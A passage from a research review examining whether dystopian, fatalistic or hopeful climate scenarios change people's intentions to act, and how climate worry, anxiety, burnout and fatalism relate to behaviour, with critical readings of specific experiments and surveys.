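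A related theory has had similar problems. People high in "system justification" see their society's arrangements as legitimate and worth protecting, and they are more likely to deny environmental problems. An earlier study reported that describing environmental action as patriotic could remove this resistance. The replication *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* found only partial and inconsistent support for this. In the megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues, however, a patriotic message got more Americans to write to their representatives.

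A deeper problem for just-world theory is that people who can't bear an unfair world can make it fairer either by denying the harm or by helping the victims. The theory needs to explain when they will choose denial, which is probably when they see no way to help. That would make it much the same as Witte's explanation, except that the motive would be a need for fairness rather than fear.

### "Fear won't do it"

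Campaigners who want gentler scenarios often cite "Fear Won't Do It" (2009), by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, who studied how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Climate Communications' *Is Doomism the New Delay?* cites it for the claim that frightening images attract attention but don't engage people personally.

O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole used mostly qualitative methods, in which people describe their reactions in their own words. This can uncover reasons that a questionnaire would not have offered. For example, a participant might explain that a picture of a parched lake bed is gripping but has nothing to do with her. These methods can also show that one picture makes the same person feel both interested and helpless, which a single score for "engagement" would hide.

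These methods provide much weaker evidence about the effects of images, because they don't compare randomly assigned groups and people are often wrong about what influences them. Some of the Edinburgh cinemagoers, for example, were probably wrong about their own habits. A person who says that a picture makes her want to give up may still sign a petition afterwards.

The title is therefore stronger than the methods justify. The study gives good reason to think that frightening images can leave people feeling that climate change is remote or beyond their control, but it doesn't show that fear never works. Climate Communications goes further, calling the belief that people need shocking into action "proven counterproductive". Tannenbaum's results don't support this, since the average fear appeal did some good, including in the few studies on the environment and society.

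### Feeling too little, or feeling pushed

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for people's failure to feel more as the number of victims grows. Almost everyone finds one child's drowning tragic, but hardly anyone feels a million times worse about a million drownings. If Slovic is right, a scenario with 200 million refugees might move viewers less than one with a single family on a roof. Sacha's account of a flood got better results than displacement statistics, which fits this idea, although the two messages also differed in other ways.

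Numbing can explain why some people feel indifferent to a dystopian scenario, but not why others are distressed by it. Adding a suffering child to the scenario to counter numbing could leave other viewers more overwhelmed.

Reactance is the urge to resist when other people seem to be restricting one's freedom. A driver who sees a flooded city followed by the words "You must give up your car" may become more attached to it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* treats reactance as one way people control their fear, but it can also occur without fear, as when a teenager ignores an order to wear a coat.

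The two explanations can lead to opposite advice. Following Witte's model means telling frightened people exactly what to do, but forceful instructions provoke reactance. Offering several effective steps and letting people choose might avoid the conflict. Bünzli and Eppler's experiments suggest that vivid scenarios can themselves feel like pressure, since realistic disaster images made people feel more strongly that someone was trying to influence them.

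But reactance is a poor explanation of fatalism, because the angry driver hasn't lost hope of affecting the future and may campaign against a new bus lane.

### Doom as a way to delay

The climate scientist Michael Mann gives a more political explanation. Climate Communications quotes him as saying, "Doom-mongering has overtaken denial as a threat and as a tactic." Mann calls the people who use this tactic "inactivists". As the evidence for climate change has grown, they have found it harder to persuade the public that nothing is wrong. But they can get much the same result by persuading worried people that it is too late, because voters who think a carbon tax is pointless have little reason to support it.

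This argument combines a psychological claim, that people who hear "it's too late" stop pushing for action, with a political claim, that opponents of climate policy encourage the message on purpose. Either could be true without the other. An oil company might promote the message and find that it makes people angrier, or the message might spread on social media because frightened people share it, without anyone planning it. Climate Communications itself says that doomists are "qualitatively different" from fossil fuel companies that try to delay action.

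Ordinary news coverage could also encourage a sense of doom, even without inactivists promoting it. In Climate Communications, Marcy Franck of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health cites an analysis of US broadcast news about climate change in 2022. More than 40% of the coverage concerned disasters such as heatwaves and water shortages, and only 6% the Inflation Reduction Act. Someone who learned about the climate only from these programmes would have heard much more about the threat than about efforts to address it.

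Climate Communications reports that 73% of adults in Europe believe that climate change is real, serious and happening now, but only 25% believe that "we can do anything to avert it" at this point. In North America the figures are 66% and 12%. The word "avert" makes these figures hard to interpret. Someone who thinks climate change is already happening could reasonably say that nobody can avert it now, and still believe that cutting emissions would prevent much of the damage. The figures also don't show that dystopian messages caused the pessimism.

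The strongest reply to Mann is that severe warnings may be accurate. If a town will probably have summers above 40°C, its hospital needs to know, even if the news makes people gloomy. Softening the warning may also lead residents to put off preparing or to feel deceived when the heat arrives. Climate Communications acknowledges some scholars' concern that overly optimistic messages encourage complacency.

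A warning does not have to suit everyone. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, which made the videos in Feinberg and Willer's second experiment, told Kaplan that strong messages can motivate people who already agree. One of the group's later advertisements used a child in much the same way, but it was aimed at Congress. Politicians can pass a climate law, so they have much less reason than an ordinary viewer to feel that nothing they do will matter.

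Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates how bad a future is from how much people can still change it. "Your town could reach 45°C in the 2050s" is a severe warning. "Your town will reach 45°C whatever we do" adds a claim about what emissions cuts can achieve, which needs its own evidence. A scenario can include the same temperature without claiming that it is inevitable, and Mann's argument, in its strongest form, is an objection only to that claim.

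Unavoidable losses are the hard cases. The sea may submerge a low-lying village even if emissions fall quickly, and a hopeful scenario in which a new wall saves it would be false. Villagers can still decide when to leave, where to rebuild and who pays, and a truthful scenario could show them doing so. It would offer them some efficacy, though they would rather have been able to save the village.

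## Do dystopian scenarios make people give up, and do hopeful ones work better?

A scenario about a low-lying village can end in three ways: the sea floods the village because nobody acted in time, the sea floods it whatever anyone does, or people act and the village survives. Both flood endings could be called "doom", but only the second implies that acting is pointless.

| Message | Example | What it says about preventing the harm |
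|---|---|---|
| The future is bad but avoidable | "If emissions keep rising, the sea will take this village." | Acting could prevent it |
| The future is bad and unavoidable | "The sea will take this village, and it's too late to stop it." | Nothing will prevent it |
| The future could be good | "If we cut emissions and raise the wall, this village will survive." | Acting could prevent it |

Many disputes about dystopian scenarios come from confusing scenarios that frighten people with scenarios that tell them it's too late. For example, the frightening text that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested made people more willing to share a climate post, but that result doesn't address Michael Mann's objection to telling people it's too late.

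### Warnings that leave room to act

Three experiments from 2020, summarised by the British Psychological Society, tested different endings to the same climate message. In one, 200 Americans read an article with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. In another, 449 Americans watched one of two versions of a video, which differed only in the last six seconds, then read the matching end of the article. The pessimistic ending still included the possibility that people could turn things around.

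Afterwards, participants rated the risk that global warming poses to health, safety or prosperity from 0 to 7. The pessimistic ending produced higher ratings than the optimistic one for both the article (5.66 compared with 5.20) and the video (5.56 compared with 5.17). These gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the one for the article was of borderline statistical significance. Neither experiment included a neutral ending, so the optimistic ending may have reassured people as much as the pessimistic one alarmed them.

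Other experiments suggest that seeing more risk often doesn't lead to action. *Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective* compared high-threat with low-threat messages in experiments with 154 and 368 people. The high-threat messages didn't strengthen people's intentions or their acceptance of climate policies. They also didn't increase avoidance, scepticism, resistance to the message or denial of guilt, the defensive reactions critics of frightening messages expect. If the larger experiment split its participants evenly between high and low threat, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 SD, so smaller effects in either direction remain possible. The researchers suggest that people have heard so many warnings that one more makes little difference.

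*Experimental Tests of an Affective Pathway to Pro-Environmental Intentions* (2026) pools eight experiments with 819 people, mostly students at the University of Salzburg in Austria. Some participants read facts about the devastating effects of climate change, such as a possible sea-level rise of half a metre to two metres by 2100. Others mostly read neutral facts, such as how much of the Earth's surface is water. The climate facts made people feel worse but no more willing to do things like save energy or change their holiday habits. Those who felt worst weren't more willing either.

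The researchers had published only two of the eight experiments before, and the other six had gone unpublished for up to a decade. This makes the result more convincing, since it doesn't rest only on experiments that journals chose to publish.

One of the eight also varied the date. People who read about effects 75 years away felt, if anything, slightly worse than those who read about effects 15 years away (0.29 compared with 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1). The gap is small, but it goes against the idea that a nearer date is more upsetting.

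In another experiment with 135 people, the same team asked some participants to deepen their feelings as they read and others to suppress them. Deepening the feelings made people feel worse but didn't significantly strengthen their intentions. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it directly changed how strongly people felt, whereas most research only compares people whose feelings already differ.

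### Telling people it's too late

The clearest test of an unavoidable future is the last of the three experiments on endings, which used a message about bees and a nationally representative sample of 1,115 Americans. Alongside the optimistic and pessimistic endings, it added a fatalistic one, in which the loss of bees would make the world "crumble" within four years and it was "too late to turn things around".

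Participants then rated, from 1 to 4, how far they agreed that their own actions influence climate change. Their answers hardly differed between the three endings, contrary to what one would expect if fatalistic messages made people feel powerless.

The researchers went further and concluded that darker endings strengthen people's belief that their behaviour matters. They based this on a mediation analysis, which found that the two darker endings stirred more emotion than the optimistic one, and that people who felt more emotion believed more strongly that their behaviour matters. But people who care about the climate are probably both more easily moved and more likely to hold that belief. Since the endings produced no overall difference in the belief, it is safer to conclude that none of them changed it.

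One reason to be cautious about this result is that the fatalistic ending may not have come across as very fatalistic. When participants rated how positive the ending was, the optimistic version averaged 4.52, the pessimistic one 3.36 and the fatalistic one 2.98. Some people may have skimmed the ending, and others may not have believed that the world would collapse in four years for lack of bees.

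The other is the question itself. A woman who thinks the planet is doomed can still agree that her actions influence climate change, because she knows her car adds to it. Asking whether anyone could still prevent the damage would have revealed more.

A survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,760 Americans seems to show the harm that critics fear. Participants read about the climate parts of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. Some first read a paragraph, which the researchers call fatalistic, saying that climate change was happening faster than feared and "may soon outpace our ability to adapt", and that humanity was causing a mass extinction. Independents who read this paragraph supported the law less than those who didn't. Some participants also learned that President Biden and leading Democrats were behind the law, which lowered support among Republicans and Independents.

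The paragraph is grim, but it doesn't say that it's too late. The description that followed said the law could help cut US emissions to 40% below their 2005 level by the end of the decade. In the terms of the table above, this is closer to a bad but avoidable future than to an unavoidable one.

The Independents may also have had a reason other than fatalism. According to the description, the law opened two million acres of public land to oil and gas leasing, and someone who has just read about a mass extinction could well decide that such a law is too weak. The researchers asked whether the law did enough to reduce the threat, but they set the answers aside because the question contained a double negative that had probably confused people. They didn't ask whether anyone could still stop climate change. The drop in support also appeared in only one of three political groups, which makes a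 chance result more likely than if all three had reacted the same way.

In July 2025 the environmentalist David Suzuki, whom 79% of Canadians know by name, said in an interview that the fight against climate change was lost. Ross, in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, reports a survey of 1,431 Canadians taken a few weeks later. About 18% recalled the "it's too late" headline. Of those who had come across it, 54% had discussed it with people around them, and the most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety.

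The helplessness fits what critics of doom messages predict, but talking to the neighbours about the climate is a form of engagement. The survey also has no comparison group. People who remember a headline about Suzuki probably follow climate news more closely than most, and they may have felt helpless before they saw the headline.

### Imagining a utopia

In 2019 the activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum, "I don't want you to be hopeful. I want you to panic." Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, tested both feelings in two experiments with 413 and 440 Americans. Participants in the first had to accept that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change, and the second followed much the same procedure.

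Some participants imagined a future in which people had largely dealt with climate change, and others a future in which they hadn't. They each chose three of ten pictures that suited that future, such as a thriving or a dying coral reef, and then described it for at least three minutes. A control group skipped this exercise. The second experiment added a group that thought about the state of the climate today. Everyone then rated their intentions to take eight kinds of action, from saving energy and signing petitions to joining disruptive protests.

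| What participants imagined | Intentions in the first experiment (1 to 7) | Intentions in the second experiment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A good future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| A bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| The climate today | No such group | 3.93 |
| Nothing | 3.63 | 3.35 |

In the first experiment, imagining a good future strengthened intentions by about 0.3 SD compared with imagining nothing. This means a randomly chosen person from the good-future group has a 59% chance of having stronger intentions than one from the control group. Imagining a bad future had no reliable effect. In the second experiment, imagining a bad future strengthened intentions by 0.45 SD compared with the control group (a 62% chance on the same measure), while imagining a good future had no reliable effect. The difference between the good and bad futures was too small to rule out chance in either experiment.

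The people who thought about today's climate had almost the same intentions as those who imagined a dystopia. Perhaps thinking about a serious problem for six minutes is enough to make people want to act on it, and setting the problem in the future adds nothing. Those who thought about the present also described it rather negatively, so for them it may not have been very different from a dystopia.

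Daysh and colleagues believe that the good future worked through hope and the bad one through fear, and that the good future also reduced fear while the bad one reduced hope. Their analysis supports this less well than it appears to, because it compares each group with the average of all three groups rather than with the control group alone. According to the published figures for the second experiment, fear averaged 3.39 among people who imagined a good future, 4.40 among those who imagined a bad one and 3.43 among the control group, who imagined nothing. The average of the three is 3.74, so the good future appears to have lowered fear by 0.35. Compared with imagining nothing, it lowered fear by only 0.04.

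The figures for hope have a similar problem. In the first experiment, people who imagined a good future had stronger intentions but were only slightly more hopeful than the control group (3.62 compared with 3.40), and chance could explain the gap in hope. In the second, they were clearly more hopeful (3.74 compared with 3.18), but their intentions were not reliably stronger.

Fear correlated more strongly with intentions than hope did (0.48 versus 0.18 in the second experiment). These correlations can't show that fear makes people act, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that frightened people generally give up.

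### A bright 2040 on paper

In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) had 382 Americans read either a control text about washing hands or one of three versions of a short blog post based on a book by the journalist Eric Holthaus. One version, "Our Dark Climate Future", described a 2040 with more heat, coastal flooding and disease because people had failed to come together. Another, "Our Bright Climate Future", described a 2040 in which they had come together. The third presented the dark future followed by the bright one.

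| Average rating (1 to 7) | Dark | Bright | Dark, then bright | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act on climate | 4.20 | 3.78 | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Hope | 2.52 | 3.99 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Fear | 3.88 | 2.07 | 3.21 | 1.63 |
| Arguing against the text | 3.09 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 2.86 |

The differences in intentions fell just short of statistical significance. The dark version came closest to showing an effect, beating the advice on handwashing by roughly a third of a standard deviation, but with about 95 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a somewhat larger effect. The bright version did hardly better than the handwashing advice, and it didn't reliably make people more hopeful or better able to imagine a good future than that advice did.

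Readers of the bright future argued against the text more than readers of the handwashing post did. That comparison is a little unfair, since few people object to handwashing. Some readers may have disliked this particular utopia, in which burning fossil fuels could be illegal and animals and rivers could have legal protection, even if they would be glad to see climate change solved. Others may have found it implausible. The AI-written letters from 2050 had a similar problem, since they made the good future seem less likely.

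The people who argued most against the hopeful scenario had said beforehand that they doubted the government or society could deal with climate change. The scenario increased hope only among people who already had above-average faith in collective action. This is a problem for using utopias to counter fatalism, because the most fatalistic readers seem to be the hardest to persuade.

Presenting the two futures together didn't help. People who read both were more afraid and less hopeful than those who read only about the bright future, and no more willing to act than the control group. The dark future always came first, so it may have affected how people read the bright one. Troy and colleagues also suggest that readers were unsure which future to expect.

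Hopeful videos have had similar results with teenagers. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a randomised trial in which 932 adolescents saw positive, negative or control "selfie" videos. Those who saw the positive videos became more hopeful on 6 of 11 questions, compared with 2 in the control group and none in the negative group. Their intentions to act didn't change significantly.

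### Can good news make people complacent?

In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this would encourage people to do more. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. According to the abstract, which the blog Desdemona Despair reproduces, the optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, so it motivated them less to help cut emissions. It also didn't make them feel more able to help, the main effect that advocates of hope expect.

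According to the paper's subtitle, focusing on progress "weakens mitigation motivation". The abstract supports a narrower claim, because it compares the optimistic message only with the pessimistic one. The result would look the same if the pessimistic message raised motivation and the optimistic one left it unchanged.

*When a bleak future comes closer* (2024) gives further evidence of complacency, and also tests whether the date matters. The researchers showed 599 people in China a public announcement about the ozone hole, styled as an article on the social media platform WeChat. The hopeful version said the hole was likely to recover, and the other warned that it would grow if nobody acted. Each version gave figures for either the near future (2028) or the far future (2065). Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much of a problem climate change is. The table shows the average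 ratings.

| | Near date | Far date |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening message | 5.90 | 5.76 |
| Hopeful message | 5.47 | 5.66 |

When the messages gave a near date, the frightening one made climate change seem more serious than the hopeful one did, by about 0.7 SD. This means a randomly chosen reader of the frightening message has a 69% chance of finding climate change more serious than a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful one. With a far date, both messages made it seem about equally serious. The near date mattered mainly because it weakened the hopeful message. Moving the frightening outcome closer made no reliable difference, which fits the many failed attempts to motivate people by reducing psychological distance.

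Personal relevance followed the same pattern, averaging about 6.0 in three of the groups and 5.78 among people who read that the ozone hole would recover soon. The effect of fear versus hope on feeling unable to help did not depend on the date.

These readers may have been sensible, since a problem that will soon go away is less serious. But the experiment would have been more informative if the message had been about climate change. The ozone hole is largely a separate problem with a different main cause, and some readers may have treated good news about one as good news about the other. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the hopeful message lowered concern below its usual level.

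Both of these studies used news of progress, not scenarios in which success depends on what people do. People have as little reason to work for a good future that will arrive anyway as they have to fight a disaster that nobody can prevent. A patient who hears "your blood pressure is coming down" may skip the tablets, but hearing "it will come down if you keep taking these" gives the patient a reason to continue.

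The experiments on imagined and written utopias found no sign that people become complacent when shown a good future that depends on what people do. Intentions were slightly higher after a good future than in the control group in both of Daysh and colleagues' experiments and in the one with the blog posts, though the increase was reliable in only one of the three. A writer who wants to avoid complacency can therefore show a village that survives, as long as the story shows the people who raised the wall and makes clear that the village would have flooded without them.

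### Does doom feel like manipulation?

A dystopian scenario could also fail because people distrust it. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) studied this with 521 UK adults. Half watched a short video warning about emotional manipulation in headlines, such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". The others watched a video about drawing. Everyone then scrolled through a simulated social media feed with four doom headlines, four ordinary climate headlines and four on other subjects, and rated the climate headlines from 1 to 7 for how manipulative they were.

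Even without the warning, people rated the doom headlines as more manipulative than the ordinary ones (4.40 compared with 3.31). The warning raised the rating for doom headlines to 5.34 and left the rating for ordinary headlines almost unchanged. It also made people more likely to dislike or flag doom headlines and less likely to share them.

People who found the doom headlines more manipulative intended to do less for the environment. Their intentions were 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale for each extra point of perceived manipulation. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that doom headlines may weaken people's intentions. But everyone saw both kinds of headline, so there was no comparison group that hadn't seen doom. Right-leaning participants also found all the climate headlines more manipulative, and they may have had weaker intentions before they saw any.

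The warning video is a better test because the researchers randomly assigned who saw it. It raised perceived manipulation by 0.94 points. If suspicion of doom headlines weakened intentions at the rate above, intentions should have fallen by 0.94 × 0.13, or about 0.12. Instead, they were slightly higher in the group that saw the warning (3.32 compared with 3.28), and chance variation is unlikely to hide a fall of 0.12 in groups of this size. It seems more likely that people with weak intentions are quicker to call a headline manipulative. The video might also have offset the fall by strengthening intentions in some other way, but there is no obvious reason why it would.

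### Measuring fatalism itself

Researchers could settle much of this by asking people, after they see a scenario, whether they think it's too late. *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) comes closest to doing this. The researchers recruited 1,542 Americans who believed in climate change and analysed the answers of 1,201. Participants read a short article that called climate change a "cliff edge", a "minefield" or, in the control version, an "issue". In some versions, "we" were driving the earth towards the cliff and "we" were cutting emissions to avoid it. Others described the same actions without saying who took them.

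Participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 6: how urgent it was to cut energy use, how likely the US was to avoid catastrophic climate change, and how much their own actions could help. The researchers counted people as doomist if they thought cutting energy use was urgent but gave a low answer to either of the other questions.

Both metaphors made people more likely to think that the US could avoid catastrophe, but only in the versions that showed people acting. A cliff edge is an alarming image, so alarming language doesn't seem to make people hopeless by itself. Neither metaphor changed how much people thought their own actions could help.

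The definition of doomism is very broad, however, because any answer from 1 to 3 counted as low. Since 96% of participants thought the problem urgent and 58% gave a low answer on avoiding catastrophe, at least 54% must count as doomists. In Canada, Ross found that only 11–12% of people believe that climate action no longer matters. The two countries differ, but the difference in questions probably explains most of the gap. A pessimist who thinks that the US will probably fail to avoid the worst may still believe that it could succeed, and campaign for a carbon tax for that reason. To tell pessimists from fatalists, researchers could ask how much of the damage countries could still prevent if they all cut their emissions quickly.

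*Wired to fail?* (2026) describes an experiment, planned for spring 2026, that was designed to measure climate fatalism directly. One group reads a popular explanation for why people do so little about the climate, which is that evolution has left them badly equipped to deal with distant, abstract threats. Another group reads about successful climate movements, and a third reads something unrelated. If the explanation makes people more fatalistic, spreading it may help to make it true. The abstract for an August 2026 conference presentation gives no results, and none seem to be public yet.

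Only one of these eleven sets of experiments, the one on metaphors, was designed to measure anything like fatalism. The trial with teenagers measured something close to the opposite, the hope that people will solve the problem. Three others, on endings, emissions news and the ozone hole, measured whether participants felt able to make a difference. The remaining six measured things like fear, intentions, policy support or avoidance after the message, so readers have to infer fatalism from the answers. Only two of those six found anything that looks like giving up. One found lower support for a climate law among Independents, and the other found weaker intentions among people who thought doom headlines were manipulative. Neither team asked those people whether they thought it was too late.

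## Are anxious and fatalistic people less likely to act?

Some people lose sleep over climate change before they see any scenario, and others have already decided that it's too late. Most experiments on messages average these people together with everyone else, so they could miss a scenario that harms a few viewers but not most. Surveys suggest that anxious people do somewhat more for the climate than others and that fatalistic people do less. It is much less clear whether anxiety and fatalism cause these differences.

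### Four different states

People use "climate anxiety" for anything from mild concern to panic attacks, and researchers have measured it in many ways, so it helps to separate four states.

| State | What it means | A question that could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Unease that leaves daily life intact | "How worried, if at all, are you about climate change?" |
| Climate anxiety | Distress that interferes with sleep, work or friendships | How often does thinking about climate change make it difficult for you to sleep? |
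| Burnout | Exhaustion with the effort to limit climate change, and a wish to withdraw from it | Does the struggle over the climate leave you feeling drained? |
| Fatalism | The belief that the bad outcome will come whatever anyone does | Could people still limit the damage if they tried? |

The questions on worry and sleep come from a UK survey by Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*. The other two questions are illustrations. The two-part definition of burnout follows Bird, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking about the future*.

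Worry and anxiety are only partly linked. In *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety*, researchers questioned the same people several times. People who worried more than others also tended to be more anxious (a correlation of 0.44). But when someone worried more than usual, they were hardly any more anxious than usual (0.11). A scenario that makes viewers worry therefore won't necessarily make them anxious.

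### How common are they?

Worry about climate change is very common. In a 2021 survey of 16- to 25-year-olds in ten countries, about 60% were very or extremely worried about it. *Climate change distress and impairment in Germany* reports a 2024 survey of adults in which more than 62% of participants said they worry about the future when they think about climate change, and more than 49% said news about it makes them feel depressed.

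Anxiety that disrupts daily life is much rarer, though the figures depend on the cutoff researchers use. Wolstenholme and colleagues asked 2,087 UK adults in 2022 and 2023 how often climate change made it hard to do things like sleep, concentrate or have fun with friends. They classed 37% as having no climate anxiety, 49% mild anxiety and 14% high anxiety. But they counted any average answer above "rarely" as high. Somebody who answered "sometimes" to one of the six questions and "rarely" to the other five would count as highly anxious, so the 14% must include many people who cope well. *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?*, a study of 1,911 people in Spain, also describes the current prevalence of eco-anxiety as low.

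About one person in nine seems to be fatalistic, at least in the few places with usable figures. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* grouped people in England aged 50 and over by their answers to several statements and labelled 11.1% of them "risk-aware but fatalistic". Similarly, 11–12% of Canadians told Ross that climate action no longer matters.

How common fatalism appears depends heavily on a question's wording, as it did in the metaphor experiment that counted most Americans as doomists. In *Climate Change*, a survey of 167 Italian professionals who treat epilepsy, only 0.6% thought that humans are unable to reduce global warming, while 28.1% thought that humans could reduce it but aren't willing to change. These specialists don't represent the public, but a vaguer question would have combined the two groups and made fatalism look nearly fifty times as common.

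Social media can also make fatalism look more common than it is. *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels* classified 29% of the Spanish-language online responses it analysed as "catastrophic thinking or fatalism". But people who feel calm about the climate have less reason to post about it, and the category includes people who fear the worst without thinking it inevitable.

### Anxious people do a little more

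The largest recent summary is the meta-analysis *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026), which covers 20 studies and 34,206 people. On average, more anxious people did more for the environment. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in anxiety account for roughly 6% (0.24 squared) of the differences in behaviour. The link was stronger for public action such as activism (0.36) than for private habits (0.22).

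The studies disagree so much that their average is a poor guide to any one group. The researchers calculated that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.22 and 0.61. Wolstenholme and colleagues describe a survey of 32 countries in which anxious people behaved in more environmentally friendly ways in 25 countries but protested more in only 12. They also cite an Australian survey in which people who felt anxious or afraid took less part in collective action.

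Their own UK results point strongly the other way. On a five-point scale, highly anxious people rated themselves 1.23 points more likely than people with no anxiety to take part in activism over the next year. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how concerned people were about climate change.

Part of this gap may come from how people fill in questionnaires. A bored participant who ticks the middle box on every question would report "sometimes" losing sleep over the climate, which counts as high anxiety, and would score 3 for activism, above the average of 2.61. A few dozen such people could make anxiety and activism appear to go together. The survey also measured only what people said they were likely to do, so it can't show whether the anxious ones followed through.

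Some anxiety scales also count action as part of anxiety. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, a study of American students, the part of the scale that measures "behavioral engagement" was the main predictor of green behaviour. The parts that measure distress and trouble functioning predicted little. The first result is unsurprising, because behavioral engagement is itself climate-friendly behaviour.

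### Which comes first?

Even a perfectly measured correlation wouldn't show that anxiety makes people act. There are at least three ways to get one:

1. Anxious people join a campaign because they want to do something about the threat.
2. Campaigners become anxious because they spend their evenings reading about floods.
3. People who love nature are more likely both to become anxious and to campaign.

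Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly, but the method of analysis matters. Suppose Asha is always anxious about the climate and always cycles to work, while Ben is never anxious and always drives. Any survey of the two will link anxiety with cycling, however often researchers repeat it. A better test is whether Asha cycles more than usual after a month in which she was more anxious than usual.

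McLean (2024), in *Do climate anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour affect one another?*, ran this test with five monthly surveys of 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand. People who were more anxious than usual one month didn't do significantly more for the environment the next. People who did more than usual didn't become less anxious either, although therapists and campaigners often recommend action as a cure.

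This is the best evidence here on whether changes in anxiety lead to changes in everyday behaviour, but anxiety was very low throughout the sample, which makes any effect of severe anxiety hard to detect. A month between surveys may also be too long. Someone who panics after a heatwave and signs a petition that evening may be back to normal by the next survey.

Studies that surveyed people only twice have found links between anxiety and action, but they can't separate Asha's ups and downs from the lasting difference between her and Ben. The 2026 meta-analysis cites one by Pavani and colleagues in which people with 1 SD more anxiety did about 0.15 SD more for the environment later. Another, *The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety*, found that anxious people went on to talk more about climate change, and that people who talked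 about it more went on to become more anxious. If that result is correct, the first two explanations on the list are both partly right.

### A year with young activists

Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, followed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35. At the start, 151 were environmental activists or volunteers and 90 were not. The activists and volunteers began with higher wellbeing than the others, but also more distress about the climate and more disruption to their daily lives because of it.

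Six months later, their climate distress had risen relative to the comparison group, mainly among the activists. But over the same period they also became more hopeful, felt more connected to other people and had fewer general symptoms of depression and anxiety. By the end of the year, the extra climate distress had gone, and their daily lives were less disrupted than expected from where they had started.

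Thompson and colleagues warn against concluding that activism causes six months of distress and then relieves it. The participants were already involved when the study began, so nobody knows how they felt before they joined. The second survey also took place in summer 2024, during the world's hottest year on record and while some British activists were facing long prison sentences. Either could have upset activists more than other people.

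Only 53% of participants answered the final survey, which is a further problem because burned-out activists seem especially likely to ignore an email about activism. The researchers gave more weight to respondents who resembled the people who dropped out, but they judged this using information from the start of the study, so they couldn't correct for later burnout. The final survey may therefore make activism look healthier than it is.

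### Making people anxious on purpose

Experiments avoid some of these problems by changing how anxious people are. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* reports two experiments in Texas, and the first shows why the researchers then studied anxiety.

In the first study, 472 people read about extreme weather. Some versions added an example, either a hurricane that hit Texas in 2019 or a cyclone that hit Africa the same year. The local example didn't make climate change feel closer or make people more willing to act. Most participants already felt close to climate change, and 45% had lived through a hurricane, so reading about another one added little.

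In the second, 414 Texans each wrote about a time when climate change had made them anxious, read and summarised an account of a recent Texas wildfire, or wrote about their evening routine. The memory task raised anxiety the most, and the wildfire task raised it somewhat. People could then check up to five sets of numbers, each earning 20 cents for a local environmental group. For each extra point of anxiety on a seven-point scale, people checked 0.38 more sets.

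The researchers conclude that making people anxious may work better than telling them about local impacts. This goes beyond their evidence, because they randomly assigned the writing but not the anxiety.

The effect would be small even if anxiety were the cause. The article reports that the writing task raised anxiety among conservatives by about half a point. At 0.38 sets per point, that comes to about 0.17 extra sets per person, or one more set for every six people.

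The experiments also tested whether people's values affect how they react. People with strong "self-transcendence" values, who care about others and about nature, became more anxious after either climate task than people who held these values less strongly. The researchers had expected a backlash from people with strong "self-enhancement" values, which centre on one's own success and pleasure, and from conservatives, but found neither. Anxiety was linked to a larger increase in policy support among conservatives than among liberals, perhaps because liberals already supported the policies.

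After accounting for anxiety, the researchers found that reading about the wildfire made people less willing to share a post about eating less meat. They suspect that the scale of the fire made one person's diet seem irrelevant, but they didn't measure people's sense of efficacy after the tasks.

### Burnout, and what relieves it

A wish to withdraw is half the definition of climate burnout, which partly explains why people who are burned out do less about climate change. It is more useful to ask what leads to burnout and whether anything reduces it.

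In two studies with more than 1,200 participants, Bird and colleagues found that people who felt more despair about the climate were also more burned out. Some participants then imagined a utopian future in which people had dealt with climate change, while others thought about practical steps towards that future, such as driving less or joining with others to press organisations to change. According to Flinders University's *Combating ‘climate burnout’* (2024), thinking about practical steps left people markedly less disengaged, while imagining the utopian future helped only sometimes. Neither reliably made people less exhausted.

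It makes sense that a plan would restore someone's willingness to help without making them less tired. A volunteer who has run a stall every Saturday for three years may need a month off more than a list of next steps. Bird and colleagues themselves warn that an overwhelming to-do list can be as demotivating as an unachievable future, as quoted in Climate Matters' *Does Attention to Climate Change Lead to Stress and Burnout?*

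Climate Matters also describes an experiment by Joshua Carlson (2025) as a test of news about climate action, but the participants read no news. A computer program trained them to quickly pick out photographs of things like wind turbines and electric cars from among neutral pictures. Afterwards they were less anxious about the climate than people without the training, but no less concerned, and their views on what they could contribute hadn't changed. This suggests it's possible to relieve anxiety without making people complacent, but the experiment didn't test whether more news about climate action would do the same.

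### Do fatalists do less?

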